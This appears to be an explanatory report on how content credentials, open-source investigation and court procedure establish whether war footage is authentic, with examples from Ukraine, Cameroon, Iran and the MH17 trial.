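When everything works as designed, a valid credential proves that the protected parts of a file have not changed since it was signed with a particular key, and shows which edits the apps recorded. Young and colleagues stress that it does not prove the content is true. Its value depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

A credential would have settled only some of the disputes about real war footage. A trustworthy signed time would have refuted the Russian bloggers' claim that Zelensky's Kupiansk video was from 2022. It would not have refuted the claim that he was standing in front of a green screen, because a phone also signs footage shot in a studio. At the Rafah aid site, a credential could have shown within minutes that a camera had recorded the cheering crowd, but not whether Hamas had blocked the road. Whoever posts a video usually writes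 the caption separately, so a video with a valid credential can still have a false caption.

A forger can also point a signing camera at a screen playing an AI-generated video, and the camera will produce an accurate record that it captured the picture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* makes this harder by checking that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image on a display.

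### Phones, cameras, newsrooms and platforms in late 2026

C2PA reached consumer cameras in 2023 with a model from Leica, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. In 2025, the Pixel 10 phones became the first to attach credentials to every photograph taken with their built-in camera app. In May 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported that Google would extend this to video on Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones within weeks.

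Apple (2026) chose a different system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that, in a special mode, the camera's sensor signs the raw data before any software has sharpened or compressed it, and the phone keeps the result as a "digital negative". If the owner decides to develop the negative, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign it. The owner then has an ordinary photograph and a reference image that shows what the sensor recorded. Unlike a list of edits, the reference image still shows anything that somebody later erases from the photograph.

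However, the owner has to switch the mode on beforehand, so a witness who reached for the phone as a missile landed would probably take an unsigned picture. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also questioned what the system proves, since someone could photograph a screen. Gregory notes that Apple has not specified whether its fraud checks cover this.

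Sony first offered its system to news organisations and has since opened it to individual photographers who buy a licence, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. In December 2026 it still worked only for photographs, which is a serious gap because much of the disputed evidence from Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran is video.

A newsroom can also sign footage after checking it. In 2024 the BBC began attaching credentials to some of the pictures and videos its BBC Verify team had examined, with an account of the checks. The signature shows that the BBC vouches for the file, but it doesn't prove that a camera produced it. It will persuade only people who trust the BBC, but it can cover footage from witnesses who have no device that signs files. It is unclear how many of large news agencies' war pictures still carry a credential when readers see them.

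Platforms are the weakest point in preserving records of origin. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools, all carrying standard signals of their origin, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the uploads and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. Because the test used AI-generated files, it doesn't measure how often a real camera's record survives, but a platform that removes C2PA data from synthetic pictures will probably remove it from authentic ones too. In 2026, TechSpot reported in *Google is making AI images easier to create* that Instagram would soon support C2PA.

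Young and colleagues suggest a way to recover lost records. The maker of a file can add an invisible watermark containing an identification number and store a copy of the manifest online. If a platform strips the manifest, software can read the number and fetch the copy.

### Stolen trust and expired signatures

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, found that the standard did not meet its own security goals. In one example, a photographer had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have warned every viewer. Months later, one approved checking tool still accepted the image as valid while another rejected it, and neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA rules make checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect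 viewers' privacy.

Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and no checking tool detected the change. This makes credentials less useful in disputes like the one over Kupiansk, which was mainly about the date. In another test, they changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and the software displayed the false location beside a valid signature. Google had left the location outside the protected part of the file so that photographers could remove it for privacy.

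A file can stop validating even if nobody has altered it. An image from an Arizona government pilot programme passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, and war crimes investigations often last much longer than that. Google's protected clock is one attempt to solve this, because a trusted time can show that a certificate was still valid when the phone used it.

Golaszewski and colleagues consider the C2PA standard promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of their suggested changes, but the April version addressed none of the remaining concerns. In August 2026, Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that an AI-generated picture could pass as an unedited Pixel photograph and that YouTube would describe a forged video as camera-captured.

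These failures matter more in war than in most other settings, because governments have the money and skill to forge signatures and strong reasons to try. People who dismiss videos by saying that AI can fake anything can now also dismiss signed videos by pointing to past forgeries. Withdrawing trust from a compromised camera or key may also stop authentic pictures it signed from validating.

### Proof that could identify the witness

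The details that make footage convincing can also lead the police to the person who recorded it. A precise location or serial number may identify a single balcony or phone. Either could lead to the arrest of witnesses like those who photographed the pavements of Shiraz. A platform that strips metadata destroys useful proof, but it also protects people who didn't know their files contained such details.

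Human rights groups have worked on this conflict for much longer than phone makers. About fifteen years ago, Gregory writes, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, began building their own capture tools because people were calling real footage from Syria fake. Their work became ProofMode, an app that records a hash and details such as time and place when users take a picture, and lets them decide whether to share this information. Another app, Tella, encrypts photographs and videos and hides them from the phone's gallery. Lawyers at the International Bar Association launched a third, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. It sends a locked copy of the footage to a server the organisation controls, so staff can later show that nobody has altered it.

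Alimardani and Rigot recommend ProofMode and Tella because they let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence. They also recommend archives that keep copies in several places, and messaging apps such as Briar that work from device to device when a state has cut the network. No app can remove the danger completely, because a guard may force someone to unlock a phone and may treat finding a documentation app on it as proof of guilt.

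Google and Apple have tried to make pictures verifiable without identifying the photographer. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, a security service could match an anonymous photograph of an atrocity to a holiday snapshot that the same person had posted under their real name. Each Pixel 10 photograph therefore has its own key and certificate, while Apple puts the same company signature on every developed reference image. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that photographers in conflict zones should not have to give up their anonymity to prove that a picture is authentic.

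Apple's protection has gaps that a witness would need to know about. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted Apple's warning that a picture shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the whole scene in front of the lens, even if the photographer had zoomed in. Apple also keeps a private record of which sensor took each reference image, so that it can withdraw trust from a compromised phone. Apple says the service that keeps this record never has access to the pictures, but the record could still interest a government looking for a photographer.

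Anonymity also limits what the signature can prove. Investigators can learn that a genuine phone took the picture, but they can't ask an unknown photographer what happened outside the frame. Jurors in the mock trial about an airstrike in Yemen had the same concern.

### The cost to unsigned footage

Signing helps people who can sign their footage, but it may harm others by making genuine unsigned footage harder to believe. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 200 of them fabricated, a realistic clip had an 82 per cent chance of being real if nobody signed genuine footage. If cameras sign 80 per cent of the 800 genuine clips, the unsigned group contains 160 genuine clips and the 180 realistic fakes, so a realistic unsigned clip has a 47 per cent chance of being real.

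| Genuine clips that carry a signature | Genuine clips left unsigned | Realistic fakes, all unsigned | Chance that a realistic unsigned clip is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 50% | 400 | 180 | 69% |
| 80% | 160 | 180 | 47% |
| 95% | 40 | 180 | 18% |

The number and quality of fakes in this example have not changed. The owners of the 640 signed clips have gained strong proof, while the other 160 owners' footage has become easier to dismiss, though it is as genuine as before. If platforms stripped the records from half of the signed clips, viewers would see 480 genuine unsigned clips, and the chance that an unsigned clip was genuine would rise again to 73 per cent, but 320 owners would lose the proof their cameras had made.

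The remaining unsigned clips would come from some groups of people more than others. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, according to The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture, and no Siri AI*. At launch, owners in the European Union could not capture reference images, and Apple left the feature out entirely in China. Older phones and most security cameras don't sign their recordings, and new devices can't sign old footage. Some witnesses will remove a credential because they are afraid of it. An army's press office can easily buy signing cameras, so in some wars the attackers may have better records than the people they attack.

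Viewers can avoid part of this injustice by considering how common signing is where a video was filmed. If almost nobody in a Sudanese town owns a phone that signs footage, a missing signature is no evidence against a video from there, and the 82 per cent figure still applies. The 47 per cent figure applies only where most honest people would have signed their footage. Viewers used to signed footage from rich countries may not make this distinction.

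Lynch and Hanna write that Google wants to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. They prefer this to dividing media into "AI" and "not AI", because when some synthetic content is labelled, people tend to assume that everything unlabelled is real. Their alternative could lead people to make the opposite mistake and assume that everything without proof is fake. Young and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research on displays and public education to keep authentic media without such proof from losing credibility.

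### Do viewers use provenance labels?

The first large experiment on C2PA-style records found both benefits and harm. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock social media feed and asked how far they trusted each picture or video and believed the accompanying claim. The participants then saw the same feed with histories they could open, and answered again. They mostly became more doubtful of deceptive media, particularly when the history showed that somebody had combined several pictures into one.

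Incomplete or invalid histories lowered trust even in honest media. Participants confused the reliability of a file's history with the reliability of the picture. This is a bad sign for war footage, because many authentic files will have broken histories as a result of patchy adoption and careless platforms. Changing the icons and the wording made no significant difference. Participants also wanted a quicker way to judge a post than opening and reading its history.

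Most later experiments tested labels on AI-generated content rather than credentials from cameras. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims that came with a labelled AI image. People had treated how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim was true. A "Captured with a camera" notice could mislead people in the same way when it appears on old footage with a false new caption.

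In LeeYouk's study, fifteen viewers each examined nine posts about the war between the United States and Iran. The posts contained AI-generated or AI-edited images, with varying amounts of information about how and why the creator had used AI. Viewers consulted this information and the creators' past disclosures, but those who approved of a disclosure did not consistently trust what the image showed. The group was small, and all the images involved AI, so the study can't show how viewers would treat a signed photograph of a real strike.

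Google reported in 2026 that people had used the Gemini app's check for AI-made media 50 million times, so there is some demand for such tools. The figure doesn't show how many people used the check or whether they believed the answers. No published experiment seems to have tested the most relevant case, in which viewers see a real war video, read an accusation that it is AI-generated, and then see a valid credential.

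### Labelling rules and real footage

Most legal duties concern synthetic media, but they affect authentic footage when platforms apply labels wrongly or people misinterpret the absence of a label. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic media as one way to do so.

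Platforms still label too few deepfakes for anyone to treat an unlabelled video as real. Rijsbosch and colleagues asked experts to examine 500 posts on subjects connected with such risks. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes the experts identified had a platform label.

The opposite error is to label a real picture as AI-made. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a photograph of an Istanbul street that got the label because somebody had removed a speck of dust with an AI tool in Photoshop. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info". C2PA can cause the same problem, since Google Photos adds credentials to an unsigned picture when somebody saves an AI edit. The only signed record attached to an authentic photograph may then be of that edit.

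European Commission guidelines from July 2026 reduce the risk of real footage being labelled as manipulated by excluding standard edits such as cropping and colour correction from the definition of manipulated content. Removing an object or modifying a face can still count, so footage might be labelled if a witness uses AI to disguise a bystander. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that a draft EU code of practice encourages AI companies to record both that content was changed and what type of change was made. A platform could then distinguish footage in which AI removed a speck of dust from footage in which it added a missile.

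*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when human-made content is mislabelled as AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that the Digital Services Act doesn't specify how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling.

In March 2026, during the fighting in Iran, X introduced a rule against posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated. Users who break it lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, or permanently if they do it again. X said it would identify such videos through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools. The rule gives people a financial reason not to post undisclosed fakes, but only if they earn money on X. It could also punish honest users, because Community Notes are sometimes wrong,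 as one was about Netanyahu's outdoor video.

A California law, AB 853, comes closer to protecting authentic footage. The version the governor signed in October 2025 forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data, starting in January 2027. From 2028, makers of new phones and cameras sold in the state must offer buyers a way to record where a picture came from. If companies apply the same design worldwide, witnesses elsewhere may benefit, but only once they own a newer device.

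## How do investigators and courts establish that war footage is authentic?

Most witnesses to a war still film on devices that don't digitally sign their recordings, so investigators usually have to authenticate the footage by other means. In an open-source investigation, they compare a recording with public material such as maps, satellite images and other people's videos. A sceptic can repeat each comparison without access to the camera or trust in the person who filmed.

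### The earliest copy

Investigators begin by looking for the earliest copy online, because people crop, compress and recaption footage as they repost it. They run still frames through reverse image search tools such as TinEye. An old copy can show that the footage predates the event it supposedly depicts. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, describes a photograph that supposedly showed the Lebanese army and Hezbollah capturing Israeli towns during the 2026 war. It was a Reuters picture of a military exercise, dated May 2023. Finding no earlier copy is much weaker evidence that footage is new, because search tools miss a lot, including nearly everything sent in private messages.

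The earliest copy of the footage may lead to the person who filmed it, who can explain where they stood and supply the original file. Investigators immediately save what they find, since the platform or the owner may delete it. They keep the download untouched, calculate its hash, and do any enlarging or brightening on a separate copy.

### A dirt road outside Zelevet

In July 2018 a video spread online in which Cameroonian soldiers led two women and two young children away at gunpoint, blindfolded them, forced them to the ground and shot them. BBC's *Cameroon* counts 22 shots. Cameroon's government at first dismissed the video as "fake news". BBC Africa Eye investigated that claim and published its findings in September.

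The reporters started with the location. The first 40 seconds of the video show a mountain range with a distinctive outline. After a tip from a Cameroonian source, they found the same ridge line on Google Earth, according to the BBC account reproduced in El Plural's *Anatomía de asesinato*. It placed the killings on a dirt road outside Zelevet, a town in the far north where the army was fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram. CJR's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* reports that they also matched trees, roads and buildings. The extra matches mattered because two ridges can look alike from some angle, but they are unlikely to have the same houses and bends in the road below them.

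Buildings also helped to date the video. One had walls in the footage but none in a satellite image from November 2014, so the killings happened later than that. Another was still standing in the footage, which meant the killings happened no later than about February 2016.

The soldiers' shadows narrowed the range further. Once investigators know from a map which way the camera faced, a shadow's direction gives the sun's compass bearing, and its length gives the sun's height. If a man of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is h/s, so the sun is 45 degrees high when his shadow is as long as he is tall. At a known place, the sun reaches a given combination of bearing and height on only two dates a year, or on one if that date is a solstice. Measurement errors widen each date into a range of days.

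The BBC used shadows and a footpath in the video to conclude that the killings took place between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The shadows also fit the period from about 7 to 23 September, when the sun follows almost the same path, but the footpath appears in satellite images only in the dry months from January to April.

The place and date did not show who fired, so the reporters used social media and their own sources to name three soldiers. By the time they published, the government had dropped its denial and announced the arrest of seven soldiers. In 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

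None of this work depended on an AI detector. A forger making the video in July 2018 would have had to include a building that no longer existed and a path visible only in the right season, with matching shadows.

### Why independent recordings are hard to fake

A forged video is harder to pass off when investigators can compare it with other footage of the same event. Recordings made by strangers from different positions should show the same order of explosions, drift of smoke and passing cars. The forger can't control the recordings already online or know which others will appear later.

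The viewer in an earlier example gave a realistic clip a 43 per cent chance of being real. If 90 per cent of real clips but only 10 per cent of realistic fakes would match satellite images of the place, a match raises that chance to 87 per cent. If an unconnected person's recording provides a second check of the same strength, the chance rises to 98 per cent. But if one government office released both recordings, anyone there who faked the first could have faked the second to match, so the chance stays near 87 per cent.

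The lack of a second recording can be informative too. In March 2026 a video seemed to show Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Tuquero compared the ship with photographs of the real carrier and found that the deck lines differed. She also points out that people near such an attack would have seen and might have filmed it. This reasoning is weaker where filming is dangerous or communications are cut. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks, and Iran had cut most communications. A real strike in those countries may well have left only one recording.

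### Real places in altered footage

Finding where a video was filmed used to be good evidence that it was authentic, because forgers could seldom imitate a real street. *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, written by WITNESS staff for the Reuters Institute, explains why this is changing for open-source intelligence (OSINT). Video generators still struggle to reproduce a real location in detail, but editing tools make it easy to add, remove or change things in genuine footage. The landmarks remain correct, which makes the altered part more believable.

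On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated the Borhan Street clip, which somebody had made by filming a monitor. Fact-checkers and forensic experts judged the video genuine. Some matched the buildings and compared the clip with other verified footage, and one investigator found the exact coordinates of the two strikes. Specialists using AI detection tools disagreed. They noticed blurring in parts of the frame and thought the explosion moved the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Factnameh, which seems to have been describing the same video, treated it as real, but WITNESS staff regard the case as unresolved.

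Nobody disputes that Israel hit Borhan Street, but people disagree about whether somebody later altered this recording. Matching the buildings to the real street can't settle that, because an edited copy would show the same buildings. Similarly, the fake video of the gate of Evin Prison that fooled major news organisations apparently began as an old photograph of the real gate. A second recording of the same few seconds on Borhan Street might settle the question.

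Investigators can also get the date wrong if they rely on only one clue. WITNESS staff tested this with a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that burned down in July 2025. They used an AI image editor to restore the building and added a security-camera timestamp of 15 October 2025. Gemini's response treated the timestamp as correct and listed the shadows and the activity in the street as support. The fire appeared in its responses only after a question about whether the building still looked like that. A person who searched for news about the building would have quickly found that it burned down before the date on the timestamp.

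If fakes improve until half of them match the satellite images, passing an independent check becomes much weaker evidence that a clip is real. In the example above, two successful checks would raise the chance that the clip is real from 43 to only 71 per cent. Investigators would need more checks, or checks of details that a forger is less likely to know about.

### Fabricated satellite images

Forgers can also fake the satellite images that investigators use for comparison. DW established that pictures the *Tehran Times* presented as a destroyed American radar in Qatar showed a naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles.

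Other forgers impersonate the companies that supply satellite images. An account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company that publishes only on Weibo and WeChat. It posted a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in flames. The tanks were in the right places, but all the plumes of smoke were at nearly the same stage of development, which suggested somebody had copied one plume several times.

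Investigators can avoid most such fakes by getting images directly from the company that operates the satellite. In 2026 this became much harder.

### The satellite restrictions of 2026

Early in the Iran war, journalists relied heavily on Planet Labs, whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Planet had been delaying the release of its images by two weeks. On 4 April it began withholding images of Iran and the surrounding conflict indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. According to CJR, the decision also covered pictures taken since about 9 March. Planet's competitor Vantor still said it was only following its own policy.

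Planet later restored access to roughly 250,000 pictures, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (July 2026). The analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in a November opinion piece for *The New York Times* that restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. They warned that without detailed pictures, investigators struggle to tell what kind of building an attack destroyed and what weapon hit it, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Planet had restored part of its service by late November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

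The argument for the restrictions is that Iran could use satellite images to find and attack American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from an American company, and Iran had other sources. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite imagery. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, but he was not sure an indefinite ban did.

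Even Lair's compromise would make authentic footage harder to defend. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. He thinks the strike on the school in Minab might have remained a disputed claim without early satellite pictures.

Journalists found substitutes, some slower or less detailed. *The Washington Post* used satellite images that Iran had released to show its own successful strikes on American bases. The reporters had good reason to distrust Iran's images, so they laid them over the latest Planet images they could get and over lower-resolution images from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme. The comparisons suggested that Iran's images were real. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged structures that Iran's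 images had not included. In total, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Their work shows that investigators can authenticate images from a party to the war if they have something independent to compare them with.

The European alternative is also limited. In November, Libnanews' *Images satellites : l’UE confirme des restrictions* (2026) reported that the EU had confirmed restrictions on its satellite images, and that an investigation had documented a 24-hour delay for images of Gaza and the West Bank.

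Emily Tripp, who directs the monitoring group Airwars, warned CJR that investigators increasingly need expensive satellite images before powerful people will believe a story of harm. People in a bombed village may therefore fail to convince anyone abroad, even with a real video and witnesses.

### From the investigator's files to the courtroom

A newsroom can publish its conclusions, but a court also needs to know how the investigators reached them and whether anyone could have changed the evidence. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, gives guidance on identifying, collecting, preserving, analysing and presenting online material. The protocol isn't binding law (Dashti, 2026, *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*), but it helps define what a careful record looks like.

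Such a record shows who made the file, if known, where it first appeared, how the investigator downloaded it, its hash, and who has had access to it since. Dashti stresses that although a hash can show that nobody changed the file after the investigator collected it, a complete fake can have a perfect record from the moment of its upload. Judges who demanded a perfect history would also exclude much genuine war footage, because messaging apps strip metadata and people lose the phones that hold the originals.

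In August 2017, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, relying partly on videos posted on social media as evidence that he had carried out or ordered executions. To issue a warrant, judges need only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, so no defence lawyer challenged the videos at trial.

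The Dutch case over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 shows how a full trial can deal with disputed footage. A missile destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. A video from that day showed a Buk missile launcher near the presumed launch site. Dutch prosecutors revealed that Russia had challenged the video's authenticity in a separate case, which victims' relatives had brought at the European Court of Human Rights, according to Bellingcat's *A Post Mortem Of Russia's Claim* (2020). DW notes that Russia had itself published faked satellite imagery about the disaster.

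In November 2022 the Dutch judges convicted three men and acquitted a fourth. They had "no doubt whatsoever" that a Buk missile fired from a particular farm field had hit the aircraft. This finding did not depend on the one video that Russia had challenged. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) lists photographs and videos of the launcher among the evidence, along with pictures of a smoke trail, satellite images, intercepted phone calls, data from transmission masts and a protected witness.

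Russia's challenge predates current AI generators. Dashti writes that no ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed claim that evidence was AI-generated or AI-manipulated, so nobody knows how the court's judges would handle one.

### A procedure for "synthetic doubt"

Dashti, a legal scholar at the University of Tehran, uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that a piece of digital evidence may be AI-generated or manipulated. Such an objection can help the person who makes it even if the judges reject it, because it may delay the trial, force the other side to pay for experts and give supporters something to repeat. But some objections will be right, and Dashti proposes a procedure for deciding which deserve a closer look.

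Suppose prosecutors offer a phone video in which a commander seems to order soldiers to shoot prisoners. They would first have to explain where the video came from, how they preserved it and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. They should disclose any C2PA record and any AI enhancement they know of, but the lack of a C2PA record would normally not count against a video from a war zone. A video central to the case would need a fuller explanation than one that only supports the testimony of several witnesses.

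The defence could then ask for a closer examination, but it would have to give a reason specific to this video, not just say that videos can be deepfaked. Two conflicting versions of the file, a gap in the record of who held it, or a strange sound at the moment of the order could be enough. A documented detector result for the exact file might also be enough, but a screenshot of the score would not be sufficient by itself.

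If judges were given a good enough reason to doubt a video's authenticity, their response would depend on how strong the doubt was and how important the video was to the case. They might hear from an expert, ask for corroborating evidence, or order the prosecution to hand over the original file. If anyone relied on an AI detector, the judges would ask which version was used on which file, how often it makes mistakes on similar footage, and whether someone else could reproduce the result. They could give the video less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

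Dashti proposes a lower standard for the earlier stages of a case. Judges considering an arrest warrant would only have to record why they trusted the digital material, while judges at trial could demand much more.

### Would the accused have to prove anything?

The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and protects the accused from any "reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". A rule requiring the defence to give reasons might seem to conflict with that protection.

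Dashti argues that the rule would require the defence to point to a problem with the video, not prove that it is fake. An unsuccessful request would not establish that the video is authentic, and the defence could still question the video's weight as evidence. The rule would also bind prosecutors who challenged a defence video. Dashti compares it with an existing rule that the accused must tell the court in advance about an alibi, which doesn't require the accused to prove innocence.

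The comparison with an alibi is weaker than it looks, because an accused person knows where they were on a given day but may know nothing about how a stranger's video was made. An innocent commander might be able to say only, "I never said those words", and Dashti's examples of good reasons don't include such a denial. The commander would need another reason, which might not be hard to find, since the examples do include missing original files, unexplained compression and a lack of corroboration for a central piece of evidence.

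This makes the rule fairer to the accused but less useful against liars. Almost every video from a war is missing its original file or has gone through unexplained compression, so a guilty commander could usually find a reason to challenge the footage too. The judges would then have to limit the delay by choosing what kind of review to order. In a strong case, where the video agrees with satellite images and several witnesses, a brief check may be enough.

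### Who can afford to object?

Proving or disproving manipulation can require original files, special software and expert witnesses. Prosecutors can usually get these more easily than defence lawyers, victims' representatives or local journalists. Dashti says judges should consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague, if the other side holds the files that would make it specific. An objector with little money could also start with a preliminary sign of manipulation and leave full technical testing until later.

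These adjustments help a defence team get an examination, but they don't pay for an expert who can understand it. Dashti accepts that the procedure can't guarantee equal access to experts, and recommends that the court have its own neutral technical advisers. These advisers would also help poorer people who offer footage as evidence. WITNESS staff worry that as verification depends more on specialised tools, courts and newsrooms will give less weight to people who know the place and language but can't afford the tools.

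Even neutral advisers would leave some cases open. WITNESS's own specialists could not reach a reliable result for over a third of the files they analysed. For such a video, the judges would have to rely mainly on witnesses, other recordings and any satellite images they could obtain.
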